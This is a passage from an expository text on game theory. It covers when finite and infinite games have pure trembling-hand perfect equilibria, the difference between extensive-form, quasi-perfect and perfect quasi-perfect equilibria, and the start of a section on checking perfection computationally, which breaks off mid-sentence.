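The argument from strictness does not apply to games like these, so a proof that they have a pure perfect equilibrium has to use the structure of their payoffs.

### Averaging the trembles into the payoffs

In Selten's model of mistakes, let every player slip with the same probability δ, and let a fixed, fully mixed strategy μᵢ pick player i's action after a slip. For every pure profile a, let

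uᵢ^δ(a) = player i's expected payoff when every player intends a.

These numbers define an ordinary finite game, with the same players and pure strategies as the original. It contains no mistakes, because the payoffs already include them. With two players, the new payoff is

(1 − δ)² · uᵢ(a₁, a₂) + (1 − δ)δ · uᵢ(a₁, μ₂) + δ(1 − δ) · uᵢ(μ₁, a₂) + δ² · uᵢ(μ₁, μ₂).

In a pure Nash equilibrium of the averaged game, no player can gain by changing their intended action alone. It corresponds to an equilibrium of the perturbed game with minimum probabilities δ · μᵢ(aᵢ) in which no player randomises on purpose. If such equilibria exist for arbitrarily small trembles, some profile of intended actions must recur as the trembles shrink to zero, and that pure profile is perfect.

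Suppose every game in a class of finite games has a pure Nash equilibrium, and averaging small trembles into the payoffs of any game in the class produces another game in the class. Then every game in the class has a pure perfect equilibrium.

The second property is harder to satisfy. Matching pennies with the option to decline has a pure equilibrium in which both players decline. If slips are equally likely to lead to each of the three actions, a player who intends Heads instead of Decline gains (1 − δ) · 2δ/3 in the averaged game. This gain is positive for every δ between 0 and 1, so averaging removes the pure equilibrium however small the trembles are.

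### Potential games

In symbols, a potential is a function P on pure profiles such that

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every player i, all actions aᵢ and bᵢ, and all actions a₋ᵢ by the others. At a profile where P is as large as possible, no player can gain by moving alone, because the gain would raise P further. A finite set of profiles always contains such a maximum, so every finite potential game has a pure Nash equilibrium.

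The potential reflects each player's incentive to change strategy, so its maximum need not be the profile that all players prefer. In the game with Down/Right, the function that is 1 at Up/Left and 0 in the other three cells is a potential. For example, when the row player moves from Up/Left to Down/Left, both the player's payoff and the potential fall by 1. When the row player moves from Up/Right to Down/Right, neither changes. The only maximum is at Up/Left, although both players get twice as much at Down/Right. The game in which Nash noticed instability, where both players get 1 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, has the same potential, because the two games differ only in amounts that depend solely on the other player's choice.

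Congestion games have potentials too. Hoefer, in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, presents the function that Robert Rosenthal used in 1973. If n_r players use resource r and the delay is then d_r(n_r), let

Φ = Σ_r [d_r(1) + d_r(2) + … + d_r(n_r)].

When a driver moves from road r to road s, the sum for r loses its last term, d_r(n_r), and the sum for s gains the term d_s(n_s + 1). Φ therefore changes by d_s(n_s + 1) − d_r(n_r), which is exactly the change in that driver's delay. Drivers want shorter delays, so −Φ is a potential.

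Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean proved that potential games are closed under averaging. The potential of the averaged game is the natural one: P^δ(a) is the expected value of P when every player intends a. To check this, compare two intentions aᵢ and bᵢ of player i while the others intend a₋ᵢ. If player i slips, which happens with probability δ, the intention makes no difference. If not, player i carries out the intention while the others play some actions x₋ᵢ, possibly including mistakes. So

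uᵢ^δ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ^δ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = (1 − δ) · E[uᵢ(aᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, x₋ᵢ)],

where E is the average over the others' possible actions. For each x₋ᵢ, the difference inside the brackets equals P(aᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − P(bᵢ, x₋ᵢ). Replacing one by the other turns the right-hand side into P^δ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P^δ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ), which is what the definition of a potential requires.

By the general argument, every finite potential game has a pure perfect equilibrium. To find one, take a sequence of values of δ that goes to zero, choose a maximizer of P^δ for each value, and let a be a profile chosen infinitely often. The equilibrium a also maximizes the original potential P. For any other profile b, P^δ(a) ≥ P^δ(b) at infinitely many values of δ, and P^δ approaches P as δ goes to zero, so P(a) ≥ P(b).

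In the game with three drivers, all six equilibria maximise −Φ. Suppose that drivers 1 and 2 intend to take road A and driver 3 intends to take road B, and that the drivers slip with probabilities ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃. Driver 1 expects a delay of

- 1 + (1 − ε₂) + ε₃ on road A
- 1 + ε₂ + (1 − ε₃) on road B.

Road A is at least as good as road B for driver 1 if ε₃ ≤ ε₂, and for driver 2 if ε₃ ≤ ε₁. Driver 3 strictly prefers road B when the trembles are small. The profile is therefore perfect, because these conditions hold for small trembles in which driver 3, who is alone on a road, slips no more often than the other two. By symmetry, the other five pure equilibria are also perfect, each with different trembles.

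However, a strategy profile that maximizes the potential is not always perfect. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean give an example in which both players always get the same payoff, so this payoff is the potential.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

P reaches its maximum of 1 in four cells: Top/Left, Top/Centre, Bottom/Left and Bottom/Right. Left weakly dominates Centre and Right because it gives 1 whatever the row player does, so only Top/Left and Bottom/Left are perfect. When the column player intends Left, Top has the higher average potential if slips to Centre are more likely than slips to Right, and Bottom does if they are less likely. Maximising P can therefore select an equilibrium that is not perfect, whereas maximising P^δ for small enough δ cannot.

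Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean find the same thing in an economic model with infinitely many choices. Two investors each divide their wealth between spending and two projects, A and B. Both projects earn the same return per unit, except that the first investor's return on A is halved if total investment in A falls below a threshold. The potential is maximised when both investors put ¾ of their wealth into A, which together exceeds the threshold. But if the second investor might slip and invest little in A, the first does better by moving the money to B, where the return doesn't depend on the threshold, so this equilibrium is not perfect. The potential is also maximised when both invest ¾ in B, and that equilibrium is perfect.

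The set of maxima is more robust than any single maximum. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean proved that it always contains a stable set in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense, and that every member of such a stable set is a pure perfect equilibrium. In the table above, the stable set consists of Top/Left and Bottom/Left.

If the maximum of P is unique, a player who deviates from it alone lowers P and loses the same amount, so the equilibrium is strict and small trembles do not matter. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean proved that almost all finite potential games have a unique maximum, meaning that these games form an open and dense set. The set is open because a small enough change to the payoffs leaves the maximum unique, as long as the game still has a potential. It is dense because an arbitrarily small change can make the maximum unique. For example, adding a tiny amount to every player's payoff at one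 of the maxima raises P there and nowhere else.

But "almost all" refers to potential games with arbitrary payoffs. The three-driver game has six maxima because the roads are identical and the drivers are interchangeable. An analyst of that road network would not remove the symmetry just to obtain a strict equilibrium. The existence theorem for perfect equilibria is useful because it applies to such games as they are.

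The proof needs P to match the size of each gain, up to a constant factor for each player, because averaging adds up gains from different situations and the sign of the sum depends on the sizes of its terms. A function that merely rises with every profitable move is not enough. Milchtaich's *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* states a theorem that a finite game has such a function exactly when profitable moves cannot form a cycle. The three-player game with R1 and R2 has one but still has no pure perfect equilibrium.

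### Supermodular games

In a supermodular game, each player's actions have an order from low to high, and raising one's own action becomes more attractive, or at least no less attractive, when others raise theirs. A depositor has more reason to withdraw money from a bank when others are withdrawing, and a firm may have more reason to adopt a technology when other firms use it. Formally, if bᵢ is higher than aᵢ and none of the others' actions is lower in y₋ᵢ than in x₋ᵢ, then

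uᵢ(bᵢ, y₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

This condition does not restrict how one player's gain compares with another's, so many supermodular games have no potential function. When an action has several components, such as a price and an advertising budget, the definition also requires that raising one component does not make raising another less attractive.

A finite game of this kind always has a pure Nash equilibrium, which can be found by an iterative process. Let bᵢ be player i's lowest best reply to x₋ᵢ, so that bᵢ is strictly better than every lower action. If the other players raise their actions, the advantage of bᵢ over each lower action cannot shrink, so no lower action becomes a best reply. The lowest best reply therefore never falls when the others' actions rise. Suppose all players start at their lowest actions and, in each round, switch to their lowest best replies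 to the previous profile. Nobody can move down in the first round, so by induction nobody moves down in any later round. Because there are finitely many actions, the process must stop, and it stops at a profile where every player is playing a best reply.

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2014), in *On equilibrium refinements in supermodular games*, proved that supermodular games, too, are closed under averaging. To see why, we can think of chance as deciding in advance who will slip and to which action. If some of player i's opponents raise their intended actions, those who slip play the same actions as before, and the rest play the same or higher ones. Player i therefore gains at least as much as before from switching to a higher action. Since this is true for every pattern of slips, it is also true on average. The averaged game is therefore supermodular and has a pure equilibrium, so by the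 general argument the original game has a pure perfect equilibrium.

In the original game, the climb may end at an imperfect equilibrium, depending on whether it starts from the bottom or the top. The game with Down/Right is supermodular if Down is ranked above Up and Right above Left. Moving from Up to Down lowers the row player's payoff by 1 against Left and leaves it unchanged against Right, and the column player's payoffs follow the same pattern. Climbing from the bottom stops at once at Up/Left, which is perfect. Descending from the top, with players moving to their highest best reply, stops at once at Down/Right, which is imperfect. In the averaged game, Up is strictly better than Down and Left is strictly better than Right, so both procedures end at Up/Left.

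### Why infinite games need stronger conditions

The general argument uses finiteness twice, first to find a profile that comes up again and again, and then to ensure that each averaged game has a pure equilibrium. When players choose from a continuous range, there may be no recurring profile, but if the set of profiles is compact, a convergent subsequence of the equilibria can take its place. The argument usually fails at the second step.

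The classic theorem on pure Nash equilibria in continuous games requires each player's payoff to be quasiconcave in that player's own choice, with no fall followed by a rise. Averages of such functions can have several peaks, which is why Carbonell-Nicolau's example on the numbers from 0 to 1 has no pure perfect equilibrium. Against player 2's choice of 0, player 1's payoff is zero until ⅞ and then rises to ¼ at 1. Against player 2's choice of 1, it rises to ½ at ½, returns to zero at ⅝ and stays there. Against ½, player 2's equilibrium choice, it is zero everywhere. If player 2 intends ½ but slips to 0 or to 1 with probability ε each, player 1 expects

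- ε/2 from choosing ½
- 0 from choosing ¾
- ε/4 from choosing 1.

The averaged payoff has two peaks with a valley between them, and the equilibrium in which player 1 chooses ¾ lies in the valley.

Weighted averaging does preserve concavity, a stronger condition that requires the payoff's graph to lie on or above the straight line between any two of its points. Carbonell-Nicolau could therefore show that games with continuous and concave payoffs on compact sets of actions have a pure perfect equilibrium. He applied the result to models of price competition, promotion tournaments, contests for political favours, and elections in which candidates are unsure how people will vote.

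An infinite potential game may have no perfect equilibrium, even if its potential has a unique maximum. In another example from Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean, player 1 chooses 1 or one of the numbers ⅔, ¾, ⅘, …, which approach 1, and player 2 chooses any number from 0 to 1. If player 2 chooses 0, both players receive player 1's number. If player 2 chooses a positive number, both receive ½, unless player 1 chose 1, in which case both receive 0. The only equilibrium, which is also the unique maximum of the potential, is for player 1 to choose 1 and player 2 to choose 0. But if player 2 might choose a positive number by mistake, player 1 does better with a number just below 1 than with 1 itself, and the closer to 1 the better, so player 1 has no best choice. The perturbed games therefore have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, and the original game has no perfect equilibrium, pure or mixed.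 The theorem for infinite potential games excludes this case by requiring that the potential never jump down at a limit, as it does here when player 1's number reaches 1 and player 2's number is positive.

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean give the example of a standard supermodular game in which two firms sell the same product and compete on price. In its only Nash equilibrium, both firms charge a price that leaves no profit. This price is weakly dominated, because a higher price never does worse and sometimes earns a profit. The existence theorem covers the game, so this equilibrium must be perfect, although a perfect equilibrium of a finite game never uses a weakly dominated strategy.

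### Two-player games in which best replies cannot cycle

A finite two-player game has a pure perfect equilibrium if it has no best-reply cycles. In each move of such a cycle, one player who is not playing a best reply switches to a best reply. Having no such cycles is a weaker condition than having an exact potential.

The proof uses the fact that a two-player Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither strategy is weakly dominated. The first step is to show that, for any opponent strategy b, a player has a pure best reply that is not weakly dominated. Suppose the opponent intends b but trembles onto every other action with a small probability, which shrinks to zero along a sequence. The player has finitely many pure strategies, so one of them is a best reply at infinitely many points in the sequence. It is a best reply to a fully mixed strategy, so nothing weakly dominates it. By continuity,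 it is also a best reply to b.

Suppose the players start at any two pure strategies that are not weakly dominated. Whenever one of them is not playing a best reply, that player moves to a best reply that is not weakly dominated. No profile can come up twice, because that would complete a cycle, and there are finitely many profiles, so the moves must stop. Both players are then playing best replies, and neither strategy is weakly dominated, because each is either a starting strategy or one chosen under the rule. The final profile is therefore a pure perfect equilibrium.

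Both restrictions in this procedure are necessary. Players who start at Down/Right never move, so they stay in an imperfect equilibrium. In the common-payoff table with Top and Bottom, Left and Centre both give a payoff of 1 against Top, so the column player may reply with Centre, which leads to an imperfect equilibrium.

The condition depends only on which replies are best, not on how much better they are. For example, if we multiply the row player's payoffs in each column of a two-player potential game by a different positive number, the game generally no longer has an exact potential. But the row player's best replies don't change, so there is still no cycle and the result applies.

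A weakly acyclic game can lack a pure perfect equilibrium. Milchtaich calls a game weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one sequence of improving moves leads to a pure equilibrium, even if other sequences cycle forever. The earlier game with two rows and three columns is weakly acyclic because the column player can leave its cycle by moving to Left. But a column player who avoids weakly dominated strategies must move to Centre instead, which restarts the cycle, and the game has no pure perfect equilibrium. Games of perfect information are also weakly acyclic but can contain cycles of best replies, so they need a separate argument.

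With three players, the procedure still stops at a pure Nash equilibrium in which no player uses a weakly dominated strategy, but that equilibrium may not be perfect, as in the three-player game with R1 and R2.

Two-player games differ from the three-player game in whose mistakes break each tie. In a two-player game, player 2's mistakes break player 1's ties, and player 1's mistakes break player 2's. Each set of mistakes can therefore be chosen to support one player's strategy without affecting the support for the other's. In the three-player game, player 3's mistakes break the ties of both other players and give them conflicting preferences, whatever the slip probabilities. With three or more players, a condition that rules out cycles would have to apply to the averaged game, where the conflict appears, and not only to the original game.

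## Games played in sequence

In a game of perfect information, such as chess, the players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Such a game always has a pure perfect equilibrium, even if payoffs tie or best replies form a cycle, and we can find one by working backwards from the end. When players have several moves each, perfection can be defined in more than one way, because a mistake may affect a player's whole plan or only a single move.

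### Trees, information sets and plans

The extensive form of a game is a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, which picks each branch with a fixed positive probability. Each end point gives every player a payoff. An information set is a group of one player's decision points that the player cannot tell apart when moving. If player 1 in matching pennies lays down a coin and covers it before player 2 chooses, player 2 has two decision points, one after heads and one after tails, both in one information set. If player 1 leaves the coin uncovered, player 2 has two information sets with one decision point each.

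A game has perfect information if every information set contains only one decision point. It has perfect recall if no player ever forgets what they once knew or did. A bridge partnership treated as a single player lacks perfect recall, because it sees one partner's hand when it makes one bid and the other partner's hand when it makes the next. According to *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, 2014), Selten argued that a game without perfect recall was a misspecified model. Most later work assumes perfect recall.

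A pure strategy in a game tree names one action at each of the player's information sets, including those that the player's own earlier moves rule out. A player may randomise over pure strategies or separately at each information set. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two methods are equivalent when the player has perfect recall. For any mixture of pure strategies, randomising separately can produce the same probability of reaching each end point, whatever the other players do.

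### Wrong plans and wrong moves

Normal-form perfection applies Selten's definition to the table of whole plans. A player who trembles picks the wrong plan and then carries it out without further mistakes. Extensive-form perfection, the concept in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, puts a separate tremble at each information set. Selten assigned each of a player's information sets to a separate agent, who has that player's payoffs and makes mistakes independently of the other agents. The table with these agents as its players is the agent normal form, and a profile is extensive-form perfect if it is a perfect equilibrium of that table. The existence theorem for tables therefore applies to every finite tree with perfect recall.

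The earlier example of a player with a safe option illustrates the difference. Player 1 either stops, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or continues to a two-by-two game. Van Damme does not specify player 2's payoff at Bottom/Right, which is set to 3 here.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, player 1 goes on and the players reach Top/Left. In the other pure equilibrium outcome, player 1 stops because player 2 plans to choose Right.

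The equilibrium in which player 1 stops is perfect in the normal form. Suppose player 1 slips into the plan "go on and play Top" with probability t and into "go on and play Bottom" with probability b. These slips add t + b to player 2's expected payoff from Left and 3b to that from Right, so Right is a best reply whenever b is at least half of t, which the normal-form definition allows. In the extensive form, however, player 1 reaches Bottom only by slipping twice, first in going on and then in choosing Bottom. If each slip has probability 0.01, t is 0.0099 and b is 0.0001, so player 2 should choose Left. Stopping is therefore not extensive-form perfect. Selten showed that an extensive-form perfect equilibrium is always subgame perfect, and this example shows that a normal-form perfect equilibrium need not be.

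If slips at different moves are independent, one mistake is also no evidence about the next, which is hard to accept after a long series of mistakes. Selten raised a difficulty of this kind in 1978 with the chain-store paradox. An incumbent plays the entry game in a series of towns, against a new entrant in each. The incumbent will give way in the last town, so fighting in the town before cannot deter anyone, and the same reasoning extends back to the first town. Intuitively, though, the incumbent would fight early entrants to deter later ones. According to van Damme, Selten concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may have limited relevance to how people behave.

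Suppose the incumbent has fought nine entrants in a row. If it fights by mistake with probability 0.01 each time, independently, nine such mistakes have probability 10⁻¹⁸. An entrant who had thought there was even a one-in-a-million chance that this incumbent likes fighting would now be almost certain of it. Later models of the paradox add a small doubt of this kind about the incumbent's payoffs, and the early entrants then stay out. Defenders of these models attribute the paradox to the original description of the market rather than to the method of solving it.

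### Selten's horse

In 1975 Selten used a three-player game, later known as Selten's horse, to show that subgame perfection was not enough. Player 1 chooses L or R. If player 1 chooses R, player 2 also chooses L or R. Player 3 moves if either of them has chosen L, but does not learn which one did.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | no move | 1, 1, 1 |
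| R | L | L | 0, 0, 1 |
| R | L | R | 4, 4, 0 |
| L | no move | L | 0, 0, 0 |
| L | no move | R | 3, 2, 2 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, R/R/L and L/R/R. At R/R/L everyone gets 1, and player 1 or player 2 would get 0 by switching to L. At L/R/R player 1 would fall from 3 to 1 by switching, player 3 would fall from 2 to 0, and player 2 does not get to move. Both equilibria are subgame perfect because the game has no proper subgame. Player 3's information set contains both the node after player 1's L and the node after player 2's L, so the part of the tree after player 1's R is not a subgame.

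L/R/R is not perfect. With trembles, player 1 chooses R by mistake with positive probability. Player 2 then gets 1 from R but almost 4 from L, since player 3 intends R, so L is player 2's only best reply. Player 1, expecting player 2 to choose L, would then prefer R, for a payoff of about 4 instead of 3.

R/R/L is perfect. Let e₁ and e₂ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 slip to L. Player 3 expects

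- from L: (1 − e₁) · e₂
- from R: 2e₁.

L is at least as good if, for example, e₂ = 3e₁ and e₁ is at most ⅓. Players 1 and 2 strictly prefer R as long as player 3 rarely trembles, so these trembles support the profile. Each player has only one information set, so the agent normal form is the same as the ordinary table, and the two kinds of perfection are equivalent here.

Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025), in *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, tested the game on 378 people. In every period, each subject decided in how many of 100 simultaneous plays to choose R. When groups changed between periods, over 50 periods, 17 per cent of plays ended at the perfect equilibrium outcome (1, 1, 1) and 37 per cent at the imperfect one (3, 2, 2). When groups stayed together for a longer session, the figures were 10 and 73 per cent.

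Those outcomes do not mean that people were playing the imperfect equilibrium, which requires player 2 to plan R with probability at least ⅓. More than half of the choices by subjects in that role fell below this, and their most frequent choice was L every time, as the argument against L/R/R recommends. In the long sessions with changing groups, player 1 tended to mix L and R about evenly, player 2 leaned towards L, and player 3 towards R. If players 2 and 3 always made those choices and player 1 mixed evenly, the average payoffs would be 3.5, 3 and 1. Nobody would earn less than at the perfect equilibrium, although player 1 could gain by always choosing R. Repetition, especially in fixed groups, gives subjects reasons for restraint that they would not have in a single play. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people learn to play the perfect equilibrium than of whether it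 is self-enforcing in one play.

### A vote for the other player

Van Damme uses a small tree to show that an extensive-form perfect equilibrium can contain a weakly dominated plan. In one interpretation of the tree, player 1 either does a task or hands it to player 2. Player 1 gets 1 if whoever does the task gets it right, and 0 otherwise. Doing the task and getting it right guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1, so this plan weakly dominates handing the task over. Normal-form perfection therefore excludes handing over.

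In the extensive form, player 1's first agent must allow for a mistake by player 1's second agent. If player 2 is no more likely to fail at the task than player 1 is, handing it over is a best reply. Some trembles meet this condition, so the equilibrium in which player 1 hands over the task is extensive-form perfect. The theorem that perfection excludes weakly dominated strategies still applies to each agent's move, but not to a player's whole plan of moves.

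In *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, Mertens (1995) constructed a game in which extensive-form perfection requires a weakly dominated choice. Two players hold a secret vote on which of them will perform an effortless task. Both get 1 if the task is done correctly and 0 if not. If both vote for the same player, that player does it. If each votes for themselves, a random draw decides, and the player chosen does not learn that there was a draw. If each votes for the other, an outsider does the task and never fails.

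Voting for oneself and then doing the task correctly is a weakly dominant plan. It never does worse than any other plan. If the other player votes for themselves and would botch the task, it leads to a random draw with an expected payoff of ½, whereas voting for the other player gives 0.

Now suppose both players intend to do the task correctly but fail with small probabilities d₁ and d₂. Their common expected payoff is the probability of success.

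| | 2 votes for 2 | 2 votes for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **1 votes for 1** | 1 − (d₁ + d₂)/2 | 1 − d₁ |
| **1 votes for 2** | 1 − d₂ | 1 |

If player 1 votes for themselves, they gain (d₂ − d₁)/2 in the first column and lose d₁ in the second. Players can also make mistakes when voting, so both columns have positive probability, and voting for themselves can be a best reply for player 1 only if d₂ is greater than d₁. Likewise, it can be a best reply for player 2 only if d₁ is greater than d₂. These conditions cannot both hold, so in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium at least one player votes for the other. If the two failure probabilities are equal, each player votes for the other.

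Each player could reasonably think they are less likely to tremble than the other. Selten's definition rules this out because it requires all players to share the same expectations about everyone's trembles, including their own. This requirement also affected the earlier example of two players betting on a third, but here it leads players to give up a weakly dominant plan.

### Allowing for other people's mistakes only

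In 1984 van Damme introduced quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for other players' past and future mistakes but assume that they will make no mistakes in their own remaining moves. Let s be a profile that gives every action positive probability. An action at one of player i's information sets is a quasi-best reply if it begins a plan that maximises player i's expected payoff from there on, when the others play s₋ᵢ and player i carries out the plan without error. The profile is ε-quasi-perfect if every action that is not a quasi-best reply has probability at most ε. A quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero.

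In the voting game, player 1 now treats d₁ as zero. Voting for themselves gains d₂/2 if player 2 does the same and loses nothing otherwise, so it is player 1's only quasi-best reply. Player 2 reasons in the same way. The only quasi-perfect equilibrium is therefore for both players to vote for themselves and do the task correctly. This equilibrium is not extensive-form perfect, so no equilibrium of the game meets both definitions.

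Quasi-perfect equilibria are always perfect in the normal form, so they never use weakly dominated strategies. For this reason, Mertens called the concept "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself" (quoted by Blume and Meier). *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) also favors quasi-perfection, and proposes as an axiom that every solution of a game contains a strategy profile equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium.

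Every finite game with perfect recall has a quasi-perfect equilibrium. Van Damme proved this indirectly, by showing that a proper equilibrium of the normal form yields a quasi-perfect outcome in any game tree with that normal form. Etessami gives a direct proof using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, object that quasi-perfection makes players too confident that they won't slip. In a one-player example, the player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or make a further move that gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Quasi-perfection allows both choices. Extensive-form perfection rules out the second because the player might slip at the further move and get 0.

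Their proposal combines the two ideas. Players allow for their own future mistakes but consider them infinitely less likely than mistakes by others. Each agent chooses a best reply, assuming that other players' agents tremble with probabilities η and the same player's other agents tremble with probabilities ξ. First ξ goes to zero while η stays fixed, and then η goes to zero. The result is a perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium. In it, the player in the one-player game takes the immediate payoff, the task in van Damme's tree is done, and both players in Mertens's game vote for themselves.

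Blume and Meier prove that every finite game with perfect recall has such an equilibrium, and that it uses no strategy that is weakly dominated in either the normal form or the agent normal form. Every such equilibrium is quasi-perfect, but it need not be extensive-form perfect, and in games like Mertens's it cannot be. The drawback of the combination is that each player thinks the others are more likely to tremble than she is. The players therefore expect different trembles, so the equilibrium is not a limit of equilibria of a single perturbed game.

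The choice between extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium matters only when there are ties. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, show that quasi-perfect equilibria coincide with sequential equilibria for almost all payoffs. Sequential equilibrium is a weaker concept in which trembles determine what players believe at each information set, but strategies have to be optimal only in the limit. Together with an earlier result by Blume and William Zame, this implies that extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria also coincide for almost all payoffs. In van Damme's tree, for example, player 1 gets exactly 1 whichever player does the task correctly. If handing over the task lowered player 1's payoff by 0.01, neither definition would allow player 1 to hand it over.

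### Why perfect information is enough

Games of perfect information are usually solved by backward induction, which starts with the last decisions, chooses the best action at each, replaces each decision with the resulting payoffs, and continues towards the root. This always gives a pure subgame perfect equilibrium, but that equilibrium may not be trembling-hand perfect. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, describes a game in which Smith chooses In or Out and, after In, Jones chooses Up or Down. Jones prefers Up. Smith gets the same payoff from Out as from In followed by Up, and less from In followed by Down. Backward induction therefore allows Smith to choose either In or Out. But if Jones might choose Down by mistake, Smith should choose Out.

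The remedy is to add the trembles before solving the tree. Suppose that at each decision point h the agent slips with probability ε, and that a slip leads to action c with a fixed positive probability σₕ(c). Let Vⱼ(c) be player j's expected payoff once play has followed action c, given the intended actions at all later points and the chance of slips there. At an end point this is simply the payoff, and at a chance move it is the average over the branches. At a decision point of player i, choose as the intended action an action c* that maximises Vᵢ(c). The value of that decision point to each player j is then

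Vⱼ(h) = (1 − ε) · Vⱼ(c*) + ε · Σ_c σₕ(c) · Vⱼ(c).

The tree is finite, so this procedure reaches the root and gives one intended action at every decision point. The resulting pure profile is an equilibrium of the perturbed agent normal form because no agent can gain by changing its intention. The agent at any decision point h cannot influence the probability of reaching h. If play reaches h, intending c gives the agent's player (1 − ε) · Vᵢ(c) plus an amount that does not depend on c, so c* is a best choice.

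As with potential games, there are only finitely many pure profiles, so one of them recurs as ε goes to zero, and that profile is perfect. Therefore *every finite game of perfect information has a pure extensive-form perfect equilibrium*.

The equilibrium may depend on the trembles. In van Damme's tree, the procedure has player 1 hand over the task if player 2 is less likely to slip than player 1, and keep it if player 2 is more likely to slip. But if ordinary backward induction has no ties, small trembles don't change any choices, and every sequence of trembles leads to the same pure equilibrium.

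### Ignoring one's own future trembles

A small change to the procedure gives a pure quasi-perfect equilibrium. Each player now calculates values on the assumption that only the others will slip. At a decision point of player i, the intended action c* maximises player i's own value Wᵢ(c), and the value of that point to player i is simply Wᵢ(c*). For every other player j, it is

Wⱼ(h) = (1 − ε) · Wⱼ(c*) + ε · Σ_c σₕ(c) · Wⱼ(c).

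Different players may assign different probabilities to the same future slip, but the calculation still works because everyone uses the same intended actions, which are already known at all later points. Each c* is the first step of an optimal error-free plan against the other players' error-prone play, so it is a quasi-best reply. Every unintended action has probability at most ε. As before, some pure profile a recurs as ε goes to zero, and this profile is quasi-perfect.

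The argument also applies to the normal form, the table of complete plans. At each stage where the profile a recurs, player i's plan aᵢ is a best reply to the others' error-prone play. Because slips occur independently at each decision point, every complete plan has positive probability, and the probability of aᵢ goes to 1 as ε goes to zero. These fully mixed strategies are a substitute sequence for a, so a is perfect under the third definition. Every finite game of perfect information therefore has a pure equilibrium that is perfect in the normal form.

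The argument extends to Blume and Meier's concept. For fixed η and ξ, each player uses the trembles ξ at their own later decision points and η at everyone else's. Some pure profile recurs as ξ goes to zero for each fixed η, and one of these profiles recurs as η gets smaller and smaller.

### What goes wrong when moves are hidden

Backward induction compares the actions at a decision point using only what comes after it. At an information set with several decision points, the comparison also depends on how likely each of them is. Those likelihoods depend on intended actions nearer the root, which the procedure has not yet determined and which may themselves depend on the choice at the information set.

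If every player in Selten's horse slips with the same small probability ε, the best replies form a circle and the perturbed game has no pure equilibrium. When player 3 intends L, players 1 and 2 intend R. Player 3 then expects 2ε from R and only ε(1 − ε) from L, so R is better. But when player 3 intends R, player 2 intends L and player 1 intends R, which makes L better for player 3. In the only equilibrium of the perturbed game, player 3 plays R with probability ¼ and player 2 plays L with probability 2ε/(1 − ε), which is more than the slip alone would produce. As ε goes to zero, so does player 2's probability of playing L, but player 3 still plays R with probability ¼. The pure perfect equilibrium R/R/L requires unequal trembles, in which player 2 slips more than twice as often as player 1.

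Matching pennies with the first coin covered has no pure perfect equilibrium, whatever trembles are chosen. If player 1 leaves the coin uncovered, the game has perfect information and pure perfect equilibria, in which player 2 always shows the opposite side and wins. Any game written as a table can also be written as a tree in which the players move in turn without seeing earlier moves, and each player then has just one agent. The games with pure Nash equilibria but no pure perfect one, including matching pennies with the option to decline, can therefore be written as trees with perfect recall and no pure extensive-form perfect equilibrium.

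A game with hidden moves can still have a pure solution, since its payoffs may guarantee one. In Mertens's voting game, the votes are secret, but all the agents have the same payoff, so the agent normal form is a potential game. The voting game therefore has a pure extensive-form perfect equilibrium, for example the one in which each player votes for the other.

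## Checking whether a given pure equilibrium is perfect

We can check that a pure profile is a Nash equilibrium by comparing each player's payoff with what that player would get from every other action. Checking that it is perfect is harder, because we have to determine whether suitable trembles exist among infinitely many possibilities. We can do this quickly with a linear program when there are two players, but nobody knows a fast method for three, and there are good reasons to doubt that one exists.

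### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a computation grows with the length of the input. Here the input is the payoff table. A table for n players with m actions each contains n · mⁿ payoffs, so a table for three players with ten actions each contains 3,000. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its cube. Computer scientists usually treat such algorithms as efficient.

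NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same sum. The certificate is the split, and an algorithm checks it by adding up each group and comparing the totals.

A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, such as the election problem mentioned earlier, would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. They usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, a fast procedure that translates each case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new problem with the same answer.

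### A linear program for two players

A two-player Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither strategy is weakly dominated. To test the row player's action c, let p_a be the probability of action a in a mixture that might dominate c. The linear program is to maximise

Σ_b [Σ_a p_a · u(a, b) − u(c, b)]

subject to

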